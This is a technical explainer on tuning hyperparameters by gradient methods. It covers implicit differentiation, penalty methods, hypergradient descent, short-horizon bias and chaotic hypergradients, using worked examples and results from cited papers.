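Implicit differentiation gives a zero gradient for the learning rate, because the learning rate does not appear in the training loss and so its column of $M$ is zero. If training stops early, or if there are several solutions, the learning rate does affect the final weights, but the formula still gives zero. The same applies to momentum and the number of training steps.

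*Graduated Optimization of Black-Box Functions* (2019) points out that stopping early also makes the formula wrong for the hyperparameters it can handle, because the training gradient is not zero. Suppose that in the one-weight example, training starts at $w = 0$ and stops after five steps with a learning rate of 0.1, when the weight is 0.742. The formula then gives a hypergradient of 0.128, whereas differentiating through the five steps gives 0.038. Both are positive because the weight is still below its ideal value of 1 and a stronger penalty would hold it back. For the converged model, the hypergradient was −0.296, so someone who tunes on short runs but intends to train to convergence would move the penalty in the wrong direction.

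### When there are many solutions

A network with more weights than training examples typically has infinitely many sets of weights with the same minimal training loss. These sets form connected valleys along which the loss is constant, so the Hessian there has no inverse.

Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, for which it predicts $w_1 + w_2$. The hyperparameter $z$ is the example's target value. The training loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - z)^2/2$ and the held-out loss is $(w_1 - 1)^2/2$. Any two weights that add up to $z$ minimise the training loss. If $z$ rises by a small amount, the optimality condition says that the weights together must rise by the same amount, but not how they divide it. The usual convention is to choose the smallest response, 0.5 for each weight, which comes from replacing the inverse Hessian with the pseudoinverse. Gradient descent from a fixed starting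 point responds in the same way here, because it always changes the two weights equally. Even so, the hypergradient depends on where training began:

| Starting weights | Trained weights at $z = 1$ | Hypergradient | Best $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

The choice of solution matters even more with a warm start, where the weights carry over from one outer step to the next. A cold start trains from the initial weights each time. Vicol and colleagues compared the two on dataset distillation, where the hyperparameters are the pixels and labels of a few synthetic training images, and on tuning a network that alters the training images. They also trained a new model with the final hyperparameters from the warm start. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the data used for tuning, where guessing would score about 10.

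| Procedure | MNIST, 1 synthetic image | MNIST, 10 synthetic images | CIFAR-10, 10 synthetic images | MNIST, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 | 89.1 | 46.9 | 84.9 |
| Warm start | 90.8 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 92.8 |
| Warm start, then retraining | 12.9 | 17.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

With a warm start, a model learned to recognise all ten digits from one synthetic image that kept changing during training. The image's label changed too, emphasising different digits at different times. Each version moved the weights only as far as the nearest solution, so the effects of earlier versions survived. The final image contained almost none of the information accumulated in the weights, so retraining on it failed. Information about the held-out data had also passed into the weights, so the held-out score overestimates how well such a model will do on new data.

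The 2019 results for altered images and the language model also came from warm starts. They show that joint tuning can produce a better model, but not that the final hyperparameters would be useful for training another one.

Retraining does work in some cases. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a separate penalty for every weight of a logistic regression on MNIST and got the best results by holding out a large share of the data for tuning, then retraining on all the data. With a positive penalty on every weight, logistic regression has only one solution, so the solution doesn't depend on the path training takes. Vicol and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of tuning weight penalties and noise levels in neural networks, in which retrained models did better than the jointly tuned ones. They suggest that the type of hyperparameter may explain the difference.

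How the inverse is approximated can also affect the result. In another experiment, Vicol and colleagues tuned the target values of 13 training points so that a regression curve passed through a single held-out point. Many choices of targets achieve this. Using more Neumann terms led to smaller targets, because the hypergradient then also accounted for the flat directions.

The assumptions behind implicit differentiation may be too unrealistic to be useful in industrial systems. Chen, He and colleagues (*Feed m Birds with One Scone*, 2026) avoided the inverse Hessian when balancing several tasks in one model at Meta, because their training loss was highly non-convex. They instead looked only one training step ahead of the current weights and estimated the hypergradient with random perturbations.

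### Combining it with unrolling

Many models go through two stages of training: pre-training on a large general dataset, then fine-tuning on a small one for a particular task. Suppose the hyperparameters $z$ affect only pre-training, which produces the weights $w$, and fine-tuning turns these into $v$. The hypergradient is

$$\nabla F(z) = \nabla \varphi(v) \, \frac{dv}{dw} \, \frac{dw}{dz}.$$

Implicit differentiation suits the last factor, because pre-training is long and backpropagating through it would take a lot of memory. But it would be useless for $dv/dw$, because the pre-trained weights are only the starting point of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning converged to the same solution from any starting point, the derivative would be zero. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues, 2021) therefore backpropagates through a few steps of fine-tuning and uses the Neumann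 series for pre-training.

They tested this on predicting protein functions, where the hyperparameters were weights for 5,000 pre-training tasks. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect ranking. It was 66.6 without pre-training and 74.7 with pre-training, and tuning the weights raised it to 78.6. Tuning also raised the score from 74.8 to 77.0 on fine-tuning tasks that were not used to tune the weights.

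In a second application, they tuned a network that controlled how strongly to distort heart recordings during pre-training. The gains were smaller, from 74.6 to 76.1 with 100 labelled recordings for fine-tuning and from 85.8 to 86.7 with 2,500. Tuning took less than twice as long as ordinary pre-training in both applications.

These experiments used a rough version of the formula. Each hyperparameter update followed only ten more steps of pre-training, so the weights may not have converged. The program also differentiated through just one step of fine-tuning, which changed only the final part of the network. On small synthetic problems, the method still performed about as well as exact differentiation through both stages.

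### Penalty methods

*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) blames the poor scaling of both implicit differentiation and unrolling on their nested loops and second derivatives. Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by turning the inner problem into a penalty term:

$$\min_{z, w} \; \varphi(w) + c \left[ L(w, z) - \min_u L(u, z) \right].$$

The bracket measures how much worse the weights $w$ fit the training data than the best possible weights. It is never negative, and a large $c$ forces it close to zero. The program trains two copies of the model, $u$ on the training loss alone and $w$ on the held-out loss plus $c$ times the training loss. Once both have converged, the derivative with respect to the hyperparameters is

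$$c \left[ \nabla_z L(w, z) - \nabla_z L(u, z) \right],$$

which contains only first derivatives. This works because the held-out loss pulls $w$ away from $u$ by approximately $-H^{-1} \nabla \varphi^\top / c$. Training the second copy therefore does the job of solving the linear system, and the difference between the two gradients replaces the product with $M$.

In the one-weight example at $\lambda = 0.5$, the first copy converges to 1.333 and the second to $(1 + 2c)/(1 + 1.5c)$. The derivative of the training loss with respect to $\lambda$ is half the square of the weight.

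| $c$ | Second copy's weight | Estimated hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | −0.169 |
| 10 | 1.313 | −0.276 |
| 100 | 1.331 | −0.294 |
| Exact | | −0.296 |

According to *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023), reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes a penalty of about $1/\varepsilon$. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) shows that the required penalty can also grow with the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. A large penalty does not by itself require smaller outer steps, but it amplifies noise. A penalty of $c = 100$ makes any random error in the difference between the two gradients 100 times larger.

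*ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to large language models, building on *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2023). Its hyperparameters set the share of fine-tuning data that comes from each source. At every iteration, the program takes one step on each copy of the model and one on the hyperparameters, with no inner loop. To save memory, it updates only one randomly chosen block of weights in each copy at a time. It uses the same training batch for both gradients with respect to the hyperparameters, so part of their noise should cancel.

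The largest model had 32 billion weights and ran on eight H100 GPUs. Among the earlier methods in the paper's comparison, those using first derivatives had reached 1.5 billion weights and those using second derivatives 110 million. A test with GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, used one source of 1,000 clean examples and another of 9,000 examples whose answers had been replaced with a full stop. The method gave the corrupted source almost no weight. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, it beat uniform sampling and two established ways of selecting data by 1 to 9 per cent. These experiments show that the method can handle large models, but they used one hyperparameter per data source, so they are little evidence of how well it would tune thousands of hyperparameters at that scale.

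The theory is also much weaker than the experiments might suggest. It assumes a strongly convex training loss, which rules out neural networks. Even then, the bound on the number of iterations needed to reduce the hypergradient to size $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-7}$, so halving the hypergradient could take 128 times as many iterations.

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, allow the training loss to have a valley of solutions. Their method samples several sets of weights with low training loss, keeps the set with the lowest held-out loss, and computes the hypergradient there with the pseudoinverse. They prove that the formula is valid if the best solution in the valley is unique. If solutions tie for best, a tiny change in the hyperparameters can switch which one is chosen, and the outer objective has a kink. Finding the best solution by sampling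 is also hard, because in a valley with $k$ dimensions, halving the bound on the sampling error takes $2^k$ times as many samples, and $k$ can be very large for a neural network.

Selecting weights by held-out loss can also hide the effect of the hyperparameters. In the two-weight example, every valley contains a solution with $w_1 = 1$, where the held-out loss is zero, so the hypergradient is zero for every $z$. Vicol and colleagues had already questioned whether choosing among solutions this way is useful for hyperparameter tuning.

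Masiha and colleagues nevertheless report the best GSM8K and MATH scores among the methods they compared, on four language models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They tuned the mixture of data sources for fine-tuning, as in the earlier language-model work, and gave every method the same training budget. Their full hypergradient would have taken too much computation for these models, so they used a version that needs less but keeps the selection step. The results therefore support selecting among solutions more than they support the pseudoinverse formula.

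## Adjusting hyperparameters during a single training run

A program can also save memory by adjusting a hyperparameter while the model trains, based on how the change would affect the loss just one or a few steps later. It then doesn't have to differentiate through earlier steps, and it needs only one training run and little extra computation. However, the resulting hypergradient leaves out all later effects of the change, and for the learning rate these can matter more than the immediate effect.

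### Hypergradient descent

Suppose gradient descent has just taken the step $w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha g_{t-1}$, where $g_{t-1}$ is the gradient at $w_{t-1}$. The derivative of the new loss with respect to the learning rate is

$$\frac{dL(w_t)}{d\alpha} = -\, g_t \cdot g_{t-1}.$$

This is the last term of the full hypergradient, the one with no $A$ matrices. A gradient descent step on $\alpha$ with step size $\beta$ then gives the rule

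$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \beta \, g_t \cdot g_{t-1}.$$

The learning rate rises when two successive gradients point in similar directions, because the last step was too short, and falls when they point in opposite directions, because the step overshot. The rule uses the last step to choose the rate for the next one, so it relies on the best rate changing slowly.

For example, suppose the loss is $w^2/2$, whose gradient is $w$, and training starts at $w = 1$ with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. The first step moves the weight to 0.9. The product of the gradients at these two weights is $0.9 \times 1$, so the learning rate rises to $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.19$.

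| Step | Learning rate | Weight after | Weight after, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.543 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.382 | 0.656 |

Luís Almeida and colleagues published this rule in 1998, but it attracted little attention. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues rediscovered it in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) and extended it to Nesterov momentum and Adam. The Adam version replaces the old gradient with the direction of Adam's last move. The method needs one extra vector in memory and one dot product per step. Baydin and colleagues also give a multiplicative version, $\alpha \leftarrow \alpha (1 + \beta \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Unlike the additive rule, this version is unaffected by multiplying the loss by a constant.

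Tests of the additive rule used two MNIST classifiers and VGG, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10. All runs started from a learning rate of 0.001. With plain gradient descent, the rate climbed to about 0.05 on MNIST and 0.025 on CIFAR-10, then fell to near zero, and the loss was much lower than with a fixed rate of 0.001. With Adam, the rate rose by at most 17 per cent before it fell. Training loss improved, but validation loss on CIFAR-10 did not.

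These results show that the rule can improve a run with a poor initial learning rate, but not that it beats a well-tuned schedule, since a learning rate of 0.001 is far too low for plain gradient descent on these tasks. The user also has to choose $\beta$, which ranged from $10^{-3}$ for gradient descent to $10^{-8}$ for Adam in these experiments. In a grid search on logistic regression, the initial learning rate mattered fairly little once $\beta$ had a good value.

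### Stacked optimisers

Gradient descent can also tune $\beta$. *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) does this with automatic differentiation, which avoids deriving a new formula for every optimiser. Ordinary training code cuts the link between the current weights and the calculation that produced them, so backpropagation stops there. The paper's code keeps one link, from the weights back to the learning rate, and cuts the links before it. Backpropagation then computes the derivative for the learning rate along with the ordinary gradients.

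Another level can tune $\beta$ in the same way. In the example, the weight after two steps is $0.81 - 0.81\beta$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is $0.729 \times (-0.81) = -0.59$. With a step size of 0.1 for this level, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.159. That step size is a new hyperparameter, which a further level could tune. Chandra and colleagues found that taller stacks were much less sensitive to the value someone chooses for the top level.

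They also tuned all four of Adam's settings: the learning rate, the two averaging coefficients and the small constant that prevents division by zero. The table gives test accuracy for a small classifier. For the last column, they retrained from scratch with the final tuned values held fixed.

| Optimiser | No tuning | Tuned during training | Retrained with final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with gradient descent tuning its learning rate | 77.5% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
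| Adam, with a second Adam tuning its learning rate | 91.1% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Adam, with a second Adam tuning all four settings | 91.1% | 94.4% | 94.8% |

Most of Adam's improvement came from tuning the learning rate alone. The retrained models did slightly better in every case, so the method helped here mainly by finding a good constant rate, and varying the rate during training brought no visible advantage.

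Automatic differentiation also hides some traps. Adam takes the square root of a running average that starts at zero, where the square root has no finite derivative, so the first backward pass fails unless the average starts at a small positive number. The averaging coefficients must also stay between 0 and 1. (The printed listing for Adam contains an error that matters to anyone copying it: it computes the new value of the second coefficient from the first.)

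### Convergence theory

For over 25 years, there was little theory to explain when hypergradient descent works. Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, proved that it converges if:

- the loss is convex and its gradient changes at a limited rate;
- the gradients are exact, with no noise from sampling batches;
- the learning rates stay within a bounded set;
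- the program skips any step that would raise the loss, while still updating the learning rate.

Their version divides the dot product by the squared length of the old gradient, so the learning-rate updates don't shrink along with the gradients. For the loss $w^2/2$, the rule becomes $\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \beta(1 - \alpha)$, which approaches the ideal rate of 1. If $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, successive steps multiply the weight by 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. A weight that starts at 1 falls to 0.003 after ten steps, compared with 0.35 at a fixed rate of 0.1.

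The proof treats the choice of learning rate as a repeated decision. Each step gets a score, the reduction in loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. Let $\gamma$ be the average score that the best fixed rate would have earned at the points the run visited, and let $\rho_K$ be the regret, a bound on how far the actual total after $K$ steps can fall short of that. If the loss $f$ has curvature of at least $\mu > 0$ and minimum $f^*$, then

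$$f(w_K) - f^* \le \big(f(w_0) - f^*\big) \Big(1 - 2\mu \max\{\gamma - \rho_K/K, \, 0\}\Big)^K.$$

The regret grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, so $\rho_K / K$ shrinks, and in the long run the method does about as well as the best fixed learning rate. Early on, $\rho_K / K$ can exceed $\gamma$, and then the bound doesn't guarantee any progress. This explains why hypergradient descent often looks unstable. Without the rule for skipping bad steps, the loss on a toy quadratic problem rose to around $10^{30}$ before it converged, and most people would have stopped the run long before that. Skipping bad steps prevents this increase but doesn't shorten the learning phase. Updating the learning rate with AdaGrad, an optimiser that scales its steps by past gradients, instead of gradient descent does shorten it.

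The theory also covers a separate learning rate for each weight, or a full matrix of learning rates. Near the minimum, the matrix version can learn the inverse Hessian and converge faster and faster. This requires the permitted matrices to include the inverse Hessian, which they usually don't in the practical version with one rate per weight.

Chu and colleagues tested the practical version, with momentum and AdaGrad, on 66 convex classification problems. They counted a problem as solved if an algorithm made every entry of the gradient smaller than $10^{-4}$ within 1,000 gradient evaluations.

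| Algorithm | Support vector machines solved (of 33) | Logistic regressions solved (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 2 |
| Adam | 26 | 11 |
| L-BFGS, storing 10 past steps | 31 | 18 |
| BFGS | 32 | 26 |
| Hypergradient descent, practical version | 32 | 21 |

BFGS and its low-memory variant L-BFGS estimate curvature from past gradients. The comparison somewhat favours hypergradient descent because the researchers searched 20 combinations of settings for it but left the BFGS methods at their defaults.

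Noisy gradients are harder to handle. *Stochastic Gradient Methods with Online Scaling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the method never converges if it evaluates each step on the batch that produced it. Suppose there are two training examples. The loss on the first is $w^2/2$ for weights between 0 and 1 and zero for negative weights. The loss on the second is its mirror image. Both are lowest at $w = 0$. The weight starts at 1, with a learning rate of 2. If the program draws the first example, the weight jumps to −1, where that example's loss is flat. The new gradient is zero, so the learning rate stays at 2. If it draws the second example, the weight doesn't move. The weight therefore jumps between 1 and −1 forever, even though each jump reduces the loss to zero on the example that caused it.

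Evaluating the step on a separate batch avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that this version converges, but only if the noise shrinks with the gradient. The required batch size can also grow with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. The version without a guarantee learned faster, so they used it in their main experiments. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it beat gradient descent and Adam with fixed learning rates of 0.001 and roughly matched the 2017 version for Adam. As in 2017, the comparison did not include a tuned schedule. It is still not known whether the method converges when the noise doesn't shrink.

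### Tuning the loss function

The same one-step view works for hyperparameters inside the training loss. Karpukhin and Savchenko (2026), in *AlignedHPO*, use it to tune settings such as the weight of each class. Let $v$ be the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights, and let $M$ be the mixed second derivative of the training loss, as in implicit differentiation. Changing the hyperparameters by a small amount $s$ changes the training gradient by $Ms$. After one step with learning rate $\alpha$, this changes the validation loss by about $-\alpha \, v^\top M s$, which leads to the update

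$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, M^\top v,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size for the hyperparameters. The update makes the training gradient point more in the direction of the validation gradient. Forward-mode differentiation computes $M^\top v$ in one pass, as in mixed-mode differentiation, however many hyperparameters there are.

This update can increase the agreement between the gradients just by making the training gradient longer, which amounts to raising the learning rate. A second version of AlignedHPO therefore maximises the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With noisy batches, maximising the cosine can end up suppressing random features of the current training gradient, so this version compares the validation gradient with a running average of training gradients instead.

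For a face-recognition model with 1,000 hyperparameters, the method computed the hypergradient in 81 milliseconds, compared with 162 for ordinary reverse mode and 974 for implicit differentiation with five Neumann terms. It used 17 per cent less memory than reverse mode and 44 per cent less than implicit differentiation. The timings exclude the validation gradient, which all three methods need.

The main accuracy test used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The model was trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. The program tuned two hyperparameters per class, using a balanced validation set and a smooth approximation of how often the model ranks a wrong example above a right one.

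| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 71.3% | 39.9% |
| Focal loss, fixed settings | 72.4% | 39.8% |
| Implicit differentiation | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| AlignedHPO, dot product | 74.8% | 40.7% |
| AlignedHPO, cosine | 74.4% | 42.0% |

The differences between the tuned methods are mostly small, and the table doesn't report variation between runs. The clearer advantage over implicit differentiation is speed. Part of the gain over the fixed losses may come from the balanced validation set, which those losses did not use.

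The method did less well on face recognition. Karpukhin and Savchenko tuned the loss separately for three benchmarks and compared the results with the standard settings. With the dot-product version, accuracy rose from 87.3 to 89.3 per cent on one benchmark but fell slightly on the other two, even though they had used each benchmark to tune its own settings. They list ignoring delayed effects as one of the method's limitations.

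### Short-horizon bias

Delayed effects are a particular problem when tuning the learning rate. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed that a rule that optimises over only the next few steps lowers the learning rate too early. This short-horizon bias, as they called it, occurs even with a quadratic loss and noisy gradients.

Let $h_i$ be the curvature in direction $i$, $a_i$ the expected squared distance from the minimum, and $s_i^2$ the variance of the gradient noise. The expected loss, measured from its minimum, is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i a_i$. One step of gradient descent changes each distance to

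$$a_i \leftarrow (1 - \alpha h_i)^2 a_i + \alpha^2 s_i^2.$$

The first term is progress towards the minimum and the second is damage from noise. The learning rate that gives the lowest expected loss after one step is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 a_i}{\sum_i h_i \,(h_i^2 a_i + s_i^2)}.$$

Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and squared distances of 0.1 and 100. Only the first has noise, with a variance of 1. The formula gives a learning rate of $0.11/1.1001$, or about 0.1. Hypergradient descent has the same target value. If each gradient comes from a new batch, the expected dot product of the first two gradients is $0.11 - 1.1001\alpha$, so on average the rule raises a learning rate below about 0.1 and lowers one above it.

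The table compares the best single-step rate, recalculated at every step, with a rate of 0.5 that drops to 0.05 for the last 50 of 300 steps.

| Steps completed | Best single-step rate | Expected loss | Held rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 250 | 0.018 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 300 | | 0.44 | | 0.05 |

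About nine tenths of the initial loss is in the flat direction, where progress requires a high learning rate for many steps. A high rate also makes the weights fluctuate in the steep direction, which immediately raises the loss, but most of this increase disappears within a few dozen steps of lowering the rate. A one-step rule measures the full increase in loss from the noise but almost none of the benefit in the flat direction.

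In a version with 1,000 directions, Wu and colleagues optimised a schedule for the loss after 250 steps, and it reached a loss of 4.25. The best fixed learning rate and momentum reached 42.19. The short-sighted rule, which uses the best values for each single step, reached 63.86, which is worse than not adapting them.

The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. On a quadratic without noise, choosing the learning rate and momentum greedily at every step is optimal. If all directions have the same curvature and noise, the greedy learning rate is optimal for gradient descent without momentum. So the good results on noise-free convex problems are weak evidence of how well greedy tuning works for neural networks trained on small batches.

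Wu and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate and momentum while training networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, looking five steps ahead. The learning rate quickly became tiny from every starting value, and training became very slow. When they used the same batch for all five steps to remove the noise, the rate became far too high and training was unstable, so ignoring the noise does not solve the problem. These results also cast doubt on Baydin and colleagues' suggestion that the falling learning rates in the 2017 experiments were a useful adaptation to the problem, because short-horizon bias would also make the rates fall.

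### Which settings tolerate a short view

Momentum seems less vulnerable. Lichtarge, Alberti and Kumar (2022) tuned a multiplier on the learning-rate schedule and Adam-style momentum in translation models with 121 million weights, in *Simple and Effective Gradient-Based Tuning of Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They updated these hyperparameters after every training step, using the loss on a single held-out batch. The learning-rate multiplier fell as fast as its step size allowed, as the theory predicts. Given a large enough step size, momentum instead settled into roughly the same gradually decreasing schedule whatever its starting value. Every run with tuned momentum beat the baseline.

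The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one, for German to English.

| Setting tuned | No tuning | Bayesian optimisation, 100 runs | Tuned during training, best of up to 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 38.6 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| Momentum | 38.6 | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| Both | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| Total hours | 7 | 708 | 43 |

Tuning the learning rate helped here despite its bias, but only when the step size was too small for the learning rate to reach the value the tuning was moving it towards. Tuning momentum improved the score in all six translation directions, by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

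On T5, a language model with 60 million weights, tuning the learning rate alone never beat the baseline, and tuning momentum alone made little difference. When the program tuned both, the learning-rate multiplier rose and then gradually fell, and training reached the baseline's final loss about three times as fast. After fine-tuning, the model did better than the baseline on 15 of 18 language tasks, with average gains of 0.4 points on one group of tasks and 1.4 on another. Short-horizon bias alone would not make the multiplier rise, and Lichtarge and colleagues leave the cause open. They tested the combination on only this one small T5 model.

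Looking only a few steps ahead is also safer when later updates can correct early mistakes. In the one-weight penalty example from the section on implicit differentiation, a one-step rule at first moves the penalty in the wrong direction. Once the weight passes its ideal value of 1, the rule starts to raise the penalty, and the weight can still come back towards 1. A learning rate that falls too early is harder to correct because it slows all the training that follows. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger batches, or optimisers that even out the curvature, might make short horizons workable. The bias from a short horizon also doesn't matter if the real task lasts only a few steps, as when a model must learn from a handful of examples.

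Another option is to let a conventional schedule set the long-term pattern of the learning rate and learn only the adjustments to it. In *SOLAR*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make these adjustments during language-model pre-training with reinforcement learning, which needs no hypergradient. Their controller can only multiply the scheduled rate by a factor within fixed limits, and each adjustment starts again from the schedule, so errors can't accumulate. They considered the change in loss after one step too noisy to use alone, so the reward also includes a longer-term trend. If the loss spikes, training returns to a saved checkpoint.

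In a model with a billion weights, this lowered perplexity from 16.5 to 14.8 for AdamW and from 14.4 to 13.8 for Muon, a newer optimiser, compared with a standard schedule. With 130 million weights, a controller without the schedule and limits reached a perplexity of 27.1. Adding them lowered it to 23.7, and adjusting each group of weights separately lowered it to 22.9.

### Testing for the bias

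The most direct test is to tune the same hyperparameter over increasingly long horizons. Wu and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate $\alpha_0$ and decay exponent $b$ of the schedule $\alpha_t = \alpha_0 / (1 + t/5000)^b$ for a small MNIST network, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best exponent was over 100 times larger for the shortest horizon than for the longest. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the one tuned for the full run. The same test applies to the length of the training segments used to tune data weights and to truncation in meta-training.

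The tuned value may not rise or fall steadily as the horizon grows. In the two-direction example, the best constant learning rate is 0.10 for one step, 0.08 for 10, 0.44 for 100 and 0.18 for 1,000. Someone who compared only 1 and 10 steps might conclude that the horizon hardly matters. The comparison should therefore cover a wide range of horizons and include at least one full-length training run with each tuned setting.

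Tuning the hyperparameters more thoroughly at a fixed horizon, with more updates or a larger step size, can also show whether the horizon is too short. It is too short if the short-term loss improves but the final model gets worse. Weak tuning can hide this, because the learning rate may never reach the low value that gives the best short-term loss. Wu and colleagues saw this in their early experiments, where poorly optimised hyperparameters sometimes got stuck at values that happened to work well.

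## Checking whether the gradient is useful

A hypergradient can be exact and still useless for tuning. It gives the slope of the outer objective at one point, and an outer step helps only if the slope stays roughly the same over that step. In long training runs, the slope often changes too much for this. It can grow or shrink by many orders of magnitude, or change sign when a hyperparameter moves slightly.

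### Exploding and vanishing hypergradients

The hypergradient contains long products of the matrices $A_t$, one for each inner step that follows a change. For a single weight with the loss $w^2/2$, starting at $w = 1$, every $A_t$ is $1 - \alpha$, and after $T$ steps

$$F(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)^{2T}}{2}, \qquad F'(\alpha) = -T(1-\alpha)^{2T-1}.$$

After 100 steps this gives:

| Learning rate | Factor per step | Final loss | Hypergradient |
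|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $-7.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | $9.5 \times 10^{7}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ |

With a learning rate of 2.1, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away, so training diverges. The hypergradient has the right sign, because a lower rate would help, but it is far too large to be useful. An outer step size of 0.1 would lower the learning rate by 1.7 billion. Minimising the logarithm of the loss instead would help here, since its derivative is only 182.

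In a direction with curvature $h$, each gradient descent step with learning rate $\alpha$ contributes a factor of $1 - \alpha h$ to the hypergradient. This factor exceeds 1 in magnitude if $\alpha h$ is above 2 or if the curvature is negative, as it is in some directions for most neural networks. A curvature of −0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.001, which compounds to about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. A hypergradient can therefore explode even while the training loss is falling normally.

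In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the eigenvalues of these matrices, both in neural network training and in other long calculations such as physics simulations. They measured the eigenvalues in a simulated walking robot controlled by a neural network. With ordinary random initial weights, many eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1, and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. After they multiplied the initial weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient no longer grew exponentially.

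Stable training can also produce misleading hypergradients for a while. In the one-weight penalty example from the section on implicit differentiation, the converged weight responds to the penalty at a rate of −0.889. Suppose training starts at zero with a learning rate of 1.3, which is high but stable:

| Inner steps | Weight | Response to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.855 | −13.7 |
| 100 | 1.325 | −1.96 |
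| 200 | 1.333 | −0.90 |
| Converged | 1.333 | −0.889 |

Each value is exact for a run that stops at that point, but the value after 20 steps is 15 times too large for the converged model. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) shows that leaving the early steps out of the differentiation reduces this error. In the example, differentiating through only the last 20 of 100 steps gives −0.79 instead of −1.96. Warm starts also reduce the error. Leaving out the early steps would be risky when tuning a learning rate, because of short-horizon bias.

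### Chaos

Divergence is easy to notice because the loss explodes along with the hypergradient. In chaotic training, the loss stays bounded, but tiny changes to the hyperparameters lead to completely different results.

Pearlmutter (1996), in *An Investigation of the Gradient Descent Process in Neural Networks*, noticed that when a small network was trained at too high a learning rate, its error often settled into a repeating cycle or fluctuated without any visible pattern, rather than converging or diverging. A quadratic loss cannot explain this, because gradient descent on a quadratic almost always converges or diverges. He therefore analysed a single weight with the loss $1 - 1/(1+w^2)$, which never exceeds 1.

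| Learning rate | What the weight does |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Converges to the minimum at 0 |
| 1 to 1.78 | Alternates between two values on opposite sides of the minimum, at equal distances |
| 1.78 to 2.07 | Alternates between two values at unequal distances |
| Above 2.07 | Repeats in ever longer cycles, then becomes chaotic |

The hypergradient can be useful even when training does not converge. In the second row, the loss settles at $1 - 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, whose derivative at $\alpha = 1.44$ is 0.289. The positive sign correctly indicates that a lower learning rate would be better.

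Chaos does spoil it, as another one-weight example shows. The loss $w^3/3 - w$ has a minimum at $w = 1$. With a learning rate of 1.5, gradient descent has an exact solution. If the starting weight is $(1 + 4\cos\theta)/3$, the weight after $T$ steps is

$$w_T = \frac{1 - 4\cos(2^T \theta)}{3}.$$

The weight stays between −1 and 1.67, and the loss between −0.67 and 0.67. But every step doubles the angle, so the derivative of the final weight with respect to the starting weight grows roughly as $2^T$ and reaches about $10^{30}$ after 100 steps. Moving the starting weight by a billionth completely changes the result after 30 steps.

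Suppose the starting weight is drawn at random from a small interval. After enough steps, the average loss is about −0.02 wherever in the range the interval lies. The slope of this average, which is what matters for tuning, is therefore practically zero, while the exact hypergradient is extremely large in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative.

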